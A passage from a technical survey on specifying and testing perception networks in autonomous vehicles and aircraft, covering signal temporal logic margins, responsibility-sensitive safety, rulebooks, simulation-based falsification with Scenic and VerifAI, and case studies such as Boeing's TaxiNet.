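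None of these properties can express the changing labels in Tempe, because each concerns a single image and its variants. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) covers sequences of frames. A TQTL formula might require that any object labelled a pedestrian with confidence above 0.7 keep that label, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds the regions that objects occupy, so a formula can also require an object's outline in one frame to overlap its outline in the next. Developers can check such formulas on recorded video without knowing the correct labels.

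A formula of this kind could flag the alternation between "vehicle" and "other" in Tempe if the software that matches objects between frames recognised the pedestrian as the same object throughout. It would not flag a label that is consistently wrong, or an object that the network never reports. In the braking example, a consistency requirement even favours the wrong network. Network A commits no violations during the 38 frames in which it reports nothing, while network B commits one every time it detects an object, because each detection vanishes in the next frame.

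In specification mining, an algorithm finds properties by looking for regularities in data or in a system's observed behaviour. Seshia and colleagues recommend it for testing learned components, where they believe a "likely specification" is good enough. An algorithm might find a rule that nobody had thought to write down, such as that the outline of a pedestrian in labelled video never grows by more than 10 per cent from one frame to the next. Testers could then look for outputs that break this rule.

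But mining also turns gaps in the data into requirements. If everyone in the videos crosses at a crosswalk, the algorithm may infer that pedestrians cross nowhere else. Uber's engineers had built a similar assumption into their system by hand, so it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet the company's test operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

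### Are component-level proofs meaningless?

A robustness proof establishes a true statement about the network f, and a failed proof can be informative, so calling such proofs meaningless is too strong. If changing each pixel by one brightness level makes the network miss a stopped lorry, the developers have found a weakness worth investigating, whether or not the car would have crashed. The criticism is justified when someone presents a proof as evidence that the network perceives correctly or that the car is safe, because a classifier that gives the same output for every input passes the same test.

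In 2017, Seshia and colleagues went further, arguing that it may be unnecessary to specify the behaviour of a learned component because engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge in a later survey that this approach has a problem of scale. Verifying a large system requires compositional reasoning, in which engineers check each component against its own specification and then combine the results. They cannot do this for a network that has no specification. The researchers had derived constraints on a network's inputs from system-level properties, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

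Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty from a robotics perspective in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They consider the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which involves how the system perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it decides to do, and how it carries out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify each of these separately, but a claim about the whole system has to connect them. For conventional systems, engineers make the connection by turning an overall target, such as fewer than one accident per million hours, into reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system. Leahy and colleagues expect this approach will have to change for autonomous systems.

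In the braking example with the latched brake, the network has to detect the obstacle in at least one of the 38 frames between 100 m and 26 m, and its false alarms must be rare enough for the car to be usable. The first is a requirement on the network's outputs that B meets and A does not, but the number 38 comes from the car's speed, brakes, camera and controller. To prove that a network meets this requirement, a verifier would also need a description of the images the camera can record over those 74 metres.

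## Stating safety as a temporal-logic property of the whole system

The requirement to detect the obstacle in at least one of 38 frames came from the requirement that the car stop before it reaches the obstacle. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from requirements like this, which describe the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system, or at least of a subsystem that contains the learned component and that engineers can describe precisely. Their example is that a car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. They expect that, in many if not most cases, such properties will be easier to write than a specification of the learned component.

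The proposal has changed over time. The paper began in July 2016 as a white paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. In the October 2017 version, the three researchers argue that specifying the learned component "may be unnecessary". By 2022, they advised specifying the system first and then deriving constraints on the component's inputs and outputs from that specification. They wrote that these constraints serve as a specification of the component, although in their braking example the constraints still only guide the search for counterexamples.

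### Signal temporal logic

A phrase such as "keeps a minimum distance" is still too loose to verify because it doesn't specify when the requirement applies or for how long. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, is a formal language for specifying requirements with this timing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds STL formulas from predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is any numerical function of the system's state x. For example, the requirement that the distance d be at least 5 m becomes d − 5 ≥ 0. Logical operators such as "not" and "and" combine predicates, and temporal operators specify when the predicates must hold.

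Every formula has two meanings. The Boolean meaning is whether a trace satisfies the formula. The quantitative meaning, the STL margin, is a number that measures how far the trace is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula.

| Formula | Holds if | STL margin |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x) is at least zero now | μ(x) |
| not φ | φ does not hold | Minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
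| φ or ψ | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| G[a,b] φ ("always") | φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now | The smallest margin of φ in that period |
| F[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some moment in that period | The largest margin of φ in that period |
| φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some moment in that period, and φ holds at every moment before it | At each moment in the period, take the smaller of ψ's margin and φ's smallest margin so far; the result is the largest of these numbers |

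Without an interval, an operator covers the whole run. Suppose that a car brakes behind another vehicle, and that a recorder stores its distance and speed once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 12 | 9 | 6.5 | 7 |
| d − 5 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Speed v (m/s) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 − v | −8 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The formula G(d ≥ 5) has a margin of 1.5, the smallest number in the third row. At its closest, the car was 1.5 m farther away than the formula required. If the distance at two seconds had been 4.2 m, the margin would have been −0.8 and the trace would have violated the formula.

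The formula F[0,3](v ≤ 2) requires the car to slow to 2 m/s or less within three seconds. Its margin is the largest number in the last row, 0.5, so the trace satisfies it. With a deadline of two seconds, the margin is −1 and the same trace fails. Unlike G(d ≥ 5), the formula (d ≥ 5) U[0,3] (v ≤ 2) requires the car to stay at least 5 m away only until it has slowed down. Its margin on this trace is 0.5.

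### Reading the margin

A trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out that a margin of exactly zero is inconclusive. If the car's minimum distance is exactly 5 m, the margin is zero for both d ≥ 5 and d > 5, but the trace satisfies only d ≥ 5.

Dreossi and colleagues define the margin of a predicate with the opposite sign. They write every predicate as p < 0 or p ≤ 0 and use p as its margin. The requirement d ≥ 5 then becomes 5 − d ≤ 0, and at 6.5 m its margin is −1.5, although the car is far enough away. This conflicts with their statement that a positive margin means satisfaction. Their experimental results follow the usual convention.

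Changing the units of a predicate can change the size of the margin but not its sign. If a specification requires both G(d ≥ 5) and F[0,3](v ≤ 2), its margin on the trace above is the smaller of 1.5 m and 0.5 m/s, which is 0.5. If the recorder had stored speeds in km/h, the second number would have been 1.8 and the combined margin 1.5, even though the car behaved the same way. Engineers therefore have to choose a sensible scale for each predicate before they compare margins.

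The margin also depends on how often the recorder takes a measurement. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that computes margins from recorded or live data, and notes that discrete-time STL considers only the sampled moments. In the example, the distance may have dropped below 6.5 m between two measurements.

Computing the margin of one trace takes only simple arithmetic, but Tumova and colleagues note that checking whether every trace of a system satisfies an STL formula is generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all systems. Falsification tools instead search for a single trace with a negative margin.

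### How the network affects the property

Dreossi and colleagues require of their braking car that

G( not (dist ≤ 0) )

where dist is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The formula contains no image, label or network parameter, so the network can affect its truth only by changing the trace. A label changes the braking command, the command changes the car's speed, and the speed changes dist.

Two simulations isolate this effect. Both use the same formula, and in both the car starts at 27 mph, 45 m from a stationary vehicle, and classifies images with AlexNet. When the picture shows the vehicle in the middle of a dimly lit road, AlexNet misses it, the car crashes, and the margin is −23.86. When the vehicle appears at the side of the picture, the car stops in time and the margin is 9.09.

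Other errors do not affect the trace. Dreossi and colleagues found a picture in which a second classifier, Inception-v3, misses a vehicle only 4.88 m away. This car uses radar for distances below 30 m, so the miss has no effect on whether it crashes. An accuracy test would still count it as a mistake, and a serious one at so short a distance.

The same formula applied to both classifiers, and would still apply if the maker replaced the camera with lidar. A local robustness property that bounds the change in each pixel would no longer apply, because lidar has no pixels. The system-level property still has to be proved again for a new network or sensor, because the verifier has to examine any new traces the system can produce.

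### The parked car

A car that never leaves its parking space will not drive into anything. Whether it satisfies the property depends on the wording. The formula G(dist > Δ), which Seshia used in 2021, fails as soon as a pedestrian walks up to the parked car. The earlier wording, with its condition "during motion", avoids this:

G( v > 0 implies d ≥ 5 )

A parked car now satisfies the formula whatever happens around it, because v > 0 is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a system must grant every request within five time units. A run with no requests satisfies the formula with a margin of 1, although it does not show that the system ever grants one. Boeing's requirement that the taxiing aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline has a similar weakness, since an aircraft that starts on the line and never moves satisfies it.

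The specification therefore has to require progress as well as safety. A reach-avoid property requires the system to reach a goal and to avoid all unsafe states on the way. In STL, "always" expresses the safety part and "eventually" the progress part:

G[0,60](d ≥ 5) and F[0,60](the car is at the junction)

The braking benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues also has this form, (d > 0) U[0,11.9] (v ≤ 0), which requires the car to stop within 11.9 seconds and not to reach the obstacle before it stops. A car that creeps towards the obstacle forever would fail, but a network that reports an obstacle in every image could pass, because the formula does not forbid braking on an empty road.

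To exclude needless braking, an engineer might let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and add

G( d ≥ 100 implies F[0,10](v ≥ 15) )

A requirement that the car reach 15 m/s within ten seconds whenever the road is clear for 100 m is too strict. If a child runs into the road two seconds into that period, the car must still reach 15 m/s before it ends. Replacing v ≥ 15 with "v ≥ 15 or d < 100" in the formula fixes this, because the requirement then lapses when an obstacle appears within 100 m.

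A system-level property can be precise and still fail to express what its author meant, and this mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports experiments in which people judged the behaviour of systems from temporal-logic specifications. The results suggest that people do not automatically understand such specifications, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are to interpret.

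### The car hit from behind

A car waiting at a red light violates G(dist > Δ) if another driver runs into it. No network or controller could have prevented this, so a verifier cannot prove the property if its model of the environment includes careless drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the more general example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

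The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and their alternative is called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). A car that follows RSS may still be in an accident but should never cause one. The model turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Change lanes without dangerously cutting anyone off.
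3. Don't insist on priority when another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent every accident that you can prevent without creating a different one.

For the first rule, they calculate the gap that a rear car needs so that it can stop even if the front car brakes hard without warning. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. The safe gap is

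d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m.

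If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must respond properly, which means accelerating by at most a during the response time and then braking by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and when it first becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to stop. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

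The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never drives backwards. A higher b_max covers more of what real drivers do but requires the car to keep a larger gap. If b_max is infinite, the last term disappears and the safe gap in the example grows to 54.35 m, the same gap the car would need behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

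The front car can be to blame for a rear-end collision. If it rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, for example, most people would blame it. RSS therefore has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, in which both must brake and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.

Later work made parts of RSS more rigorous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to the definition of responsibility and finds that two cars in the same accident may then assign different start times to the dangerous situation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody can formally derive the consequences of the RSS rules because they are stated as equations of motion and not in a logic. It restates the rules as obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS do not collide in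 the direction of travel.

These rules concern the actual gap between the cars. If a perception network estimates the gap at 40 m when it is 25 m, the car in the example will not brake and will violate the rule, even though its software applied the formula correctly to the estimate it received.

### Rules that conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey all its rules. If an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop in time, it may have to cross a solid line to avoid it. A specification that joins the rules with "and" is false whichever path the car takes, so it gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

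In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule assigns a number to each possible outcome, zero if the outcome complies and larger for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that y violates more than x does. Crossing the line is therefore better than hitting the obstacle if the collision rule has higher priority. The designers can leave some priorities open, in which case the rulebook does not rank certain outcomes against each other.

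The choice of function matters most when a violation is unavoidable. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car slows down as much as possible even if it cannot avoid the impact. The STL margin of "no collision" would not serve this purpose. In the AlexNet example, the margin of −23.86 is a distance, apparently because the simulated car drives on through the obstacle, and it does not measure the car's speed at impact.

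Priorities can also lead a planner to choose a harder collision. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planning software false input showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle harder.

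Whether that choice is right is not a technical question. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set the rules and priorities about safety and liability. Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, whereas G(dist > Δ) is a single rule.

### Measurable quantities

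Requiring a car to stay 5 m from "any object" is too strict, because the car could not drive down a street with parked cars on both sides and would have to stop for a plastic bag. Engineers must therefore decide which objects count and what distance each requires, so the specification has to use words like "pedestrian" again.

In a system-level property, "pedestrian" refers to a person in the street, not a pattern of brightness values. In a simulator, the program that creates the scene contains the type and position of every object. On a real road, people can usually establish afterwards who was there and how far away the car was. The investigators of the Tempe crash could determine that the car had hit a pedestrian at 39 mph without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a sensor. The rules of RSS and most of those in a rulebook also depend on distances, speeds and positions. People can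 measure whether a car complied with these rules, though they may disagree about the right values.

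## Searching for system failures caused by perception errors

A falsifier can check a property such as G(dist > 0) on every run of a simulated car and use the STL margins to guide its search. A run of the braking car depends on little more than its initial speed and distance, but adding a camera makes it also depend on the images. These are hard to search because nearly all possible images are noise. Collecting images that the classifier gets wrong is not enough, because many of those errors don't affect whether the car crashes.

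Dreossi and colleagues therefore divide the search, an approach they call compositional falsification. One tool identifies the starting conditions under which a perception error could cause a crash, and another searches for errors only under those conditions.

### The region of uncertainty

The first simulations leave out the real classifier. A stand-in takes the correct answer from the simulator, which stores the obstacle's position, and a falsification tool called Breach runs the car from many initial speeds and distances. This gives U⁺, the set of starting conditions from which the car satisfies the property if the classifier is always right. A second stand-in always gives the wrong answer, and the same procedure gives U⁻. The region of uncertainty is the difference between the two sets:

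U_rou = U⁺ \ U⁻

It contains the starting conditions that are safe with a perfect classifier but unsafe with one that is always wrong.

Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as it detects a stationary obstacle. Its radar never fails within 30 m, and only its camera can detect anything farther away.

| Start | Braking distance | Classifier always right | Classifier always wrong | In the region? |
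|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 35 m away | 37.5 m | Crash | Crash | No |
| 12 m/s, 50 m away | 24 m | Stops 26 m short | Stops 6 m short | No |
| 15 m/s, 50 m away | 37.5 m | Stops 12.5 m short | Crash | Yes |

In the first row, the car crashes even with perfect perception, so the fault is elsewhere in the design. In the second, the radar alone is enough to prevent a crash. The outcome depends on the classifier only in the third row. That row's region covers about 8 per cent of this car's starting conditions, for speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 m.

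The second tool then looks for images that the real classifier gets wrong and that match a start in the region. Breach runs the complete system, with the real classifier, on those starts and images. A crash is a counterexample for the actual model, because the run uses neither stand-in. If there is no crash, the tools revise the region and repeat the search until they find a counterexample or run out of time.

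The method assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst case, which is reasonable for a car that brakes when it detects an object, but not for every design. Uber's software in the Tempe crash discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed, so a label that alternated between right and wrong could do more harm than one that stayed wrong. In such a system, some starting conditions might be safe with both the always-right and always-wrong stand-ins but unsafe with the real network, and the region would leave them out. For a network that estimates distance, "always wrong" also has no clear meaning until someone specifies the size of the error.

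### The two braking studies

Dreossi and colleagues searched for misclassified images by varying three numbers between 0 and 1 rather than individual pixels. The numbers set a car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness in generated pictures of a desert road. They had AlexNet and Inception-v3 each classify 1,000 of these pictures, spread evenly over the possible combinations, and interpolated between the results to map where each network misses the car. On 300 further pictures, the map's prediction differed from the network's result 8.7 per cent of the time for AlexNet and 17.3 per cent for Inception-v3, so the maps can be used to choose images to test but cannot replace the networks. AlexNet's map showed that the network tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but not those in either lane.

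The first study used the braking car that relies on its camera only beyond 30 m, modelled in Simulink, a widely used simulation package. One start in the region of uncertainty was 25 mph at 40 m. That distance fixed one of the three numbers at 0.2. AlexNet's map showed misses at a brightness of 0.2 when the sideways position was between 0.4 and 0.5, so the researchers chose the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.2). The car crashed. They tested other starts in the same way:

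| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | STL margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |

Dreossi and colleagues mark the last three as benign misclassifications, in which the network was wrong but the car did not crash. Moving the vehicle to the side of the picture prevented the crash at a starting speed of 31 mph, as it did at 27 mph. The margin at 31 mph rose from −24.38 to 12.41.

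The Inception-v3 error at 4.88 m, well within radar range, did not affect the outcome, because from that distance the car crashes at any initial speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever the classifier outputs.

In the second study, set in Udacity's driving simulator, the researchers trained a small network on 1,000 road images to recognise cows. It classified 95 per cent of the validation images correctly. They then tested the network directly, without the two stand-ins, varying the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. They found a cluster of misclassified images and an isolated one. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision with the cow.

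AlexNet dates from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015, so the studies show how the method works but not how often a current network would miss a car.

### Scenes as programs

Three numbers are enough to describe one car on one road. For more complicated scenes, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes through probability distributions and constraints, and each execution of the program draws one scene from that family. In an early version of the language, the line

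ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ (0, 2000)

places an aircraft up to 8 m to either side of a runway's centreline and up to 2,000 m along it, with every position equally likely.

Distributions can also depend on one another. In the program that Fremont and colleagues wrote for TaxiNet, the probability of no rain is 2/3, in which case all six cloud types are equally likely. Otherwise, the rain has an intensity between 25 and 100 per cent, and the program allows only clouds that can produce rain. A falsifier that chose clouds and rain independently would waste runs on unrealistic combinations, such as heavy rain from a clear sky.

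To run each test, the VerifAI toolkit samples a scene, simulates the complete system in it, computes the margin and stores the result in a table with the scene's parameters. An ordinary Scenic program has fixed distributions, but a falsifier must change its choices as results come in, so Fremont and colleagues extended the language with parameters that VerifAI sets. For example, a program in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives another car's speed as VerifaiRange(7, 10). VerifAI chooses the speed from that range, while the program still picks the intersection at random.

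VerifAI offers several ways to choose:

- Random sampling ignores earlier results.
- Halton sampling also ignores them but spreads its choices evenly. For times between 6 am and 6 pm, a Halton sequence might begin with noon, 9 am, 3 pm and 7.30 am, always filling one of the larger gaps.
- Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the margins so far and picks a promising next test.
- Cross-entropy sampling gradually shifts probability towards the parameter values that produced failures.

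### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers its TaxiNet network without describing the training images, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be. Their Scenic program varied six parameters: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading (up to 30 degrees off), the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Since the aircraft could start 8 m from the centreline, it could not satisfy Boeing's 1.5 m requirement from the first moment. Fremont and colleagues weakened the requirement to

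F[0,10] G( |p| ≤ 1.5 )

where p is the distance from the centreline in metres. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft satisfied the property only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent it left the runway. These figures depend on the program's distributions, which make a start 30 degrees off course as likely as one pointing straight ahead, so they don't estimate how often the system would fail in normal use.

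The table of results was more useful than the failure rate. Plotting the margin against each parameter showed that the system did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off if it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

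In a third pattern, which was harder to explain, the system did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but better under the clouds at 2 pm. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter. They tested this explanation by running the system at different times of day under a clear sky, with and without shadows in the simulator. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

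Next, they retrained the network on new images sampled from the Scenic program, keeping the number of images the same. They also tried Halton sampling and including more images from the crossing and the start of the runway.

| Network | Runs that satisfied the property | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
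| Retrained with more images from the problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. The last network handled the crossing better, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. That network did worse than the other two retrained networks over the rest of the runway.

Training on failures does not necessarily produce a safer system, and it can even backfire. Starting from the network in the second row, Fremont and colleagues added 20 per cent more images and continued training. The property held in 85 per cent of runs with ordinary scenes as the extra images, 82 per cent with scenes from a failure distribution found by cross-entropy sampling, and 73 per cent with images of the crossing alone.

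### Fewer simulations, richer scenes

Four thousand 30-second runs add up to more than 33 hours of simulated taxiing. Much recent research is on finding failures with fewer runs.

One way to find system failures is to search a model that takes less compute to run than the system itself. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network on recorded runs to predict the system's state from the initial state, the control inputs and the time. They then use network verifiers and attack algorithms to look for an input for which the network predicts an unsafe state, and run the real system on that input. If the real system stays safe, they exclude the input and search again. The method thus uses tools for component-level properties to search for system-level failures. A second version replaces the network with a decision tree, which is quicker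 to train and whose branches show which combinations of inputs lead to violations.

Another way to search for failures is to have a language model propose the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of up to ten earlier runs, including the margin and the moment that determined it. In one benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Random sampling never found a violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, and the best competing tool needed 4.8 simulations on average. The language model found one on the first simulation every time, since it could infer what to try from the name "throttle".

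On 21 specifications from an annual falsification competition, the language model ranked first on 14, including two ties. It found no falsifying input on four others, with a limit of 100 simulations per attempt instead of the competition's 1,500. On another, for a neural-network controller, it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten with an average of 38.6 simulations. The benchmarks are public, so the language model may have seen them in training, which would make its first guesses better than they would be on unseen problems.

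None of these benchmarks includes a camera, so they do not show how well the language model would find perception failures. But scene parameters such as cloud type and time of day have meaningful names, so the approach might suit a Scenic program.

Language models also help write the scenes. Chang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn summaries of California collision reports into Scenic programs for 27 near-accident scenarios, and most of the programs needed only minor corrections. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a similar process that generates 2,000 random variations of each reconstructed crash while keeping its basic geometry. The self-driving software Autoware drives the simulated car.

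Chang and colleagues tested two driving agents in their near-accident scenarios and in 200 ordinary ones. They judged each run by a rulebook with 19 rules, from not hitting pedestrians to passenger comfort, and counted it as a counterexample if the agent broke at least one. In ordinary traffic, 77 to 98 per cent of the runs were counterexamples, but this is a poor measure of danger because breaking any rule is enough. Their error value is more informative because it takes the rules' priorities into account. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the broken rules' weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the rule-based agent in scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the average error value rose from 0.127 in ordinary traffic to 0.470 in the near-accident scenarios.

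### End-to-end driving and a warehouse robot

Many newer driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, without a separate classifier and controller. The property "no collision" still applies to them.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents, most of them end-to-end, in the CARLA simulator. They varied one measured quantity in small steps to find where each agent's behaviour changes, rather than searching for failures. In one test, two parked cars left a corridor that narrowed in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The agent's car was 1.84 m wide, and the researchers classed the four narrowest corridors, up to 2.07 m, as blocked. Each agent drove three times at each width.

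The agent TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs at blocked corridors, but it also failed to enter in 8 of the 24 runs where it could have passed. BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped at a blocked corridor and hit the parked cars every time. The standard driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. On the blocked corridors, SimLingo averaged 52.2 on this score, while the agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A falsifier searching for low scores would therefore move away from SimLingo's collisions and towards runs in which a car correctly stops.

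Another test changed only what the agent saw, by placing 14 different objects at the roadside, each reaching 0.5 m into the lane and leaving about 8 m free. TFv6 passed 12 of them without trouble in every run but did not pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two runs out of three. Since the free space was the same each time, the difference must come from how the agent responds to the objects, though each object was tested in only three runs.

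Bulat and colleagues applied the same method to a warehouse robot that had to pass through gaps between shelves and stacked goods, with a neighbouring aisle open as a detour. Its end-to-end navigation policy, X-Mobility, got through cleanly in 40 of 115 runs at passable gaps and stopped at blocked gaps in only one of the three test layouts. Two versions with further training passed more gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at blocked ones, a trade-off similar to the one seen with TaxiNet.

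These experiments also revealed problems with the simulator. Five repeats of one CARLA run with identical settings produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged, so rerunning a counterexample may not reproduce it. Of 23 objects considered for the roadside test, seven passed every check beforehand but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. A falsifier that doesn't check for this movement could report a crash with a rolling object as a failure of the driving agent.

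### Failures outside the search

A search that finds no failures does not prove a system safe, and these searches were sparse. Dreossi and colleagues used 1,000 pictures for three parameters, or about ten values per parameter. Covering TaxiNet's six parameters as densely would take a million runs. Fremont and colleagues made 4,000 runs, or about four values per parameter, so they could easily have missed a failure that occurs only in a small region of the parameter space.

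The search also cannot find a failure whose cause never appears in the scenes. All the pictures in the first braking study show a single car on the same desert road, so they provide no evidence of how AlexNet would perform in a city at dusk. Choosing the parameters requires judging what might matter. Fremont and colleagues, for example, originally included a tyre mark on the runway but dropped it after finding that it had almost no effect.

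The failures a search finds depend on the simulator as much as on the parameters. In the TaxiNet study, no parameter described the aircraft's shadow, but the simulator drew shadows according to the time of day and the clouds, so the search still found failures caused by the shadow. Those failures disappeared when the researchers switched shadows off. A simulator without shadows would not have revealed this fault. A simulator can also produce unrealistic images that cause failures that would not recur on a real runway.

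### Perception or control?

After finding failures, engineers need to know which part of the system to fix. Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of TaxiNet's estimates. The aircraft then satisfied the property every time, so the researchers concluded that the network's errors had caused all the failures.

This test shows that perfect perception would have prevented the failures, but a different controller might have prevented some of them too. Network B, which detected an obstacle only in every tenth frame, caused no crashes until the designer made the brake wait for three detections in a row. Perfect labels would prevent all the crashes that followed, so anyone relying on the replacement test would attribute them to the network, even though the designer had changed only the braking rule.

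The same question applies to the Simulink study. AlexNet's error led to a crash from 40 m away, but the radar should have detected the vehicle from 30 m. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop within 30 m by decelerating at about 2.1 m/s², which is gentle for an emergency. Unless the car had sped up considerably by the 30 m point, firmer braking would have prevented the crash without any change to the network.

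End-to-end systems often have no estimate to replace with the true value, but Bulat and colleagues could still compare agents that receive different information. In one test, a vending machine stood partly in the lane but always left at least 2.32 m free. TFv6 hit it in all 36 runs, and better perception alone would probably not have prevented these collisions. A rule-based agent that receives the positions of objects directly from the simulator also hit it in all 36 runs, and TFv6 had learned from that agent's driving. PlanT 2.0, which also receives a list of objects instead of images, passed cleanly in only 6 of 108 runs, while HiP-AD, which relies on six cameras, passed cleanly in 20 of 36.

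Even when the replacement test indicates that the network caused a failure, it does not show how accurate the network needs to be. TaxiNet's controller succeeded with error-free estimates, which no real network will provide.

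## Proving closed-loop safety with a model of the camera

To prove that the braking car stops in time, a verifier has to account for every image the camera could record in every state the car can reach. No formula gives these images. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is also no established method for modelling the images a system might encounter in the real world.

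One way around this is to use a simulator. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) works backwards from failures to the states that lead to them, simulating how the controller responds in each state. The resulting numerical approximation helps engineers find failures, but a proof of safety needs a model of the camera that a verifier can analyse.

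### A network in place of the camera

A perception surrogate is a function g that takes a state s and a list z of latent variables and returns an image. The latent variables account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as differences in lighting. If z can take any value in a set Z, the model's possible images in state s are

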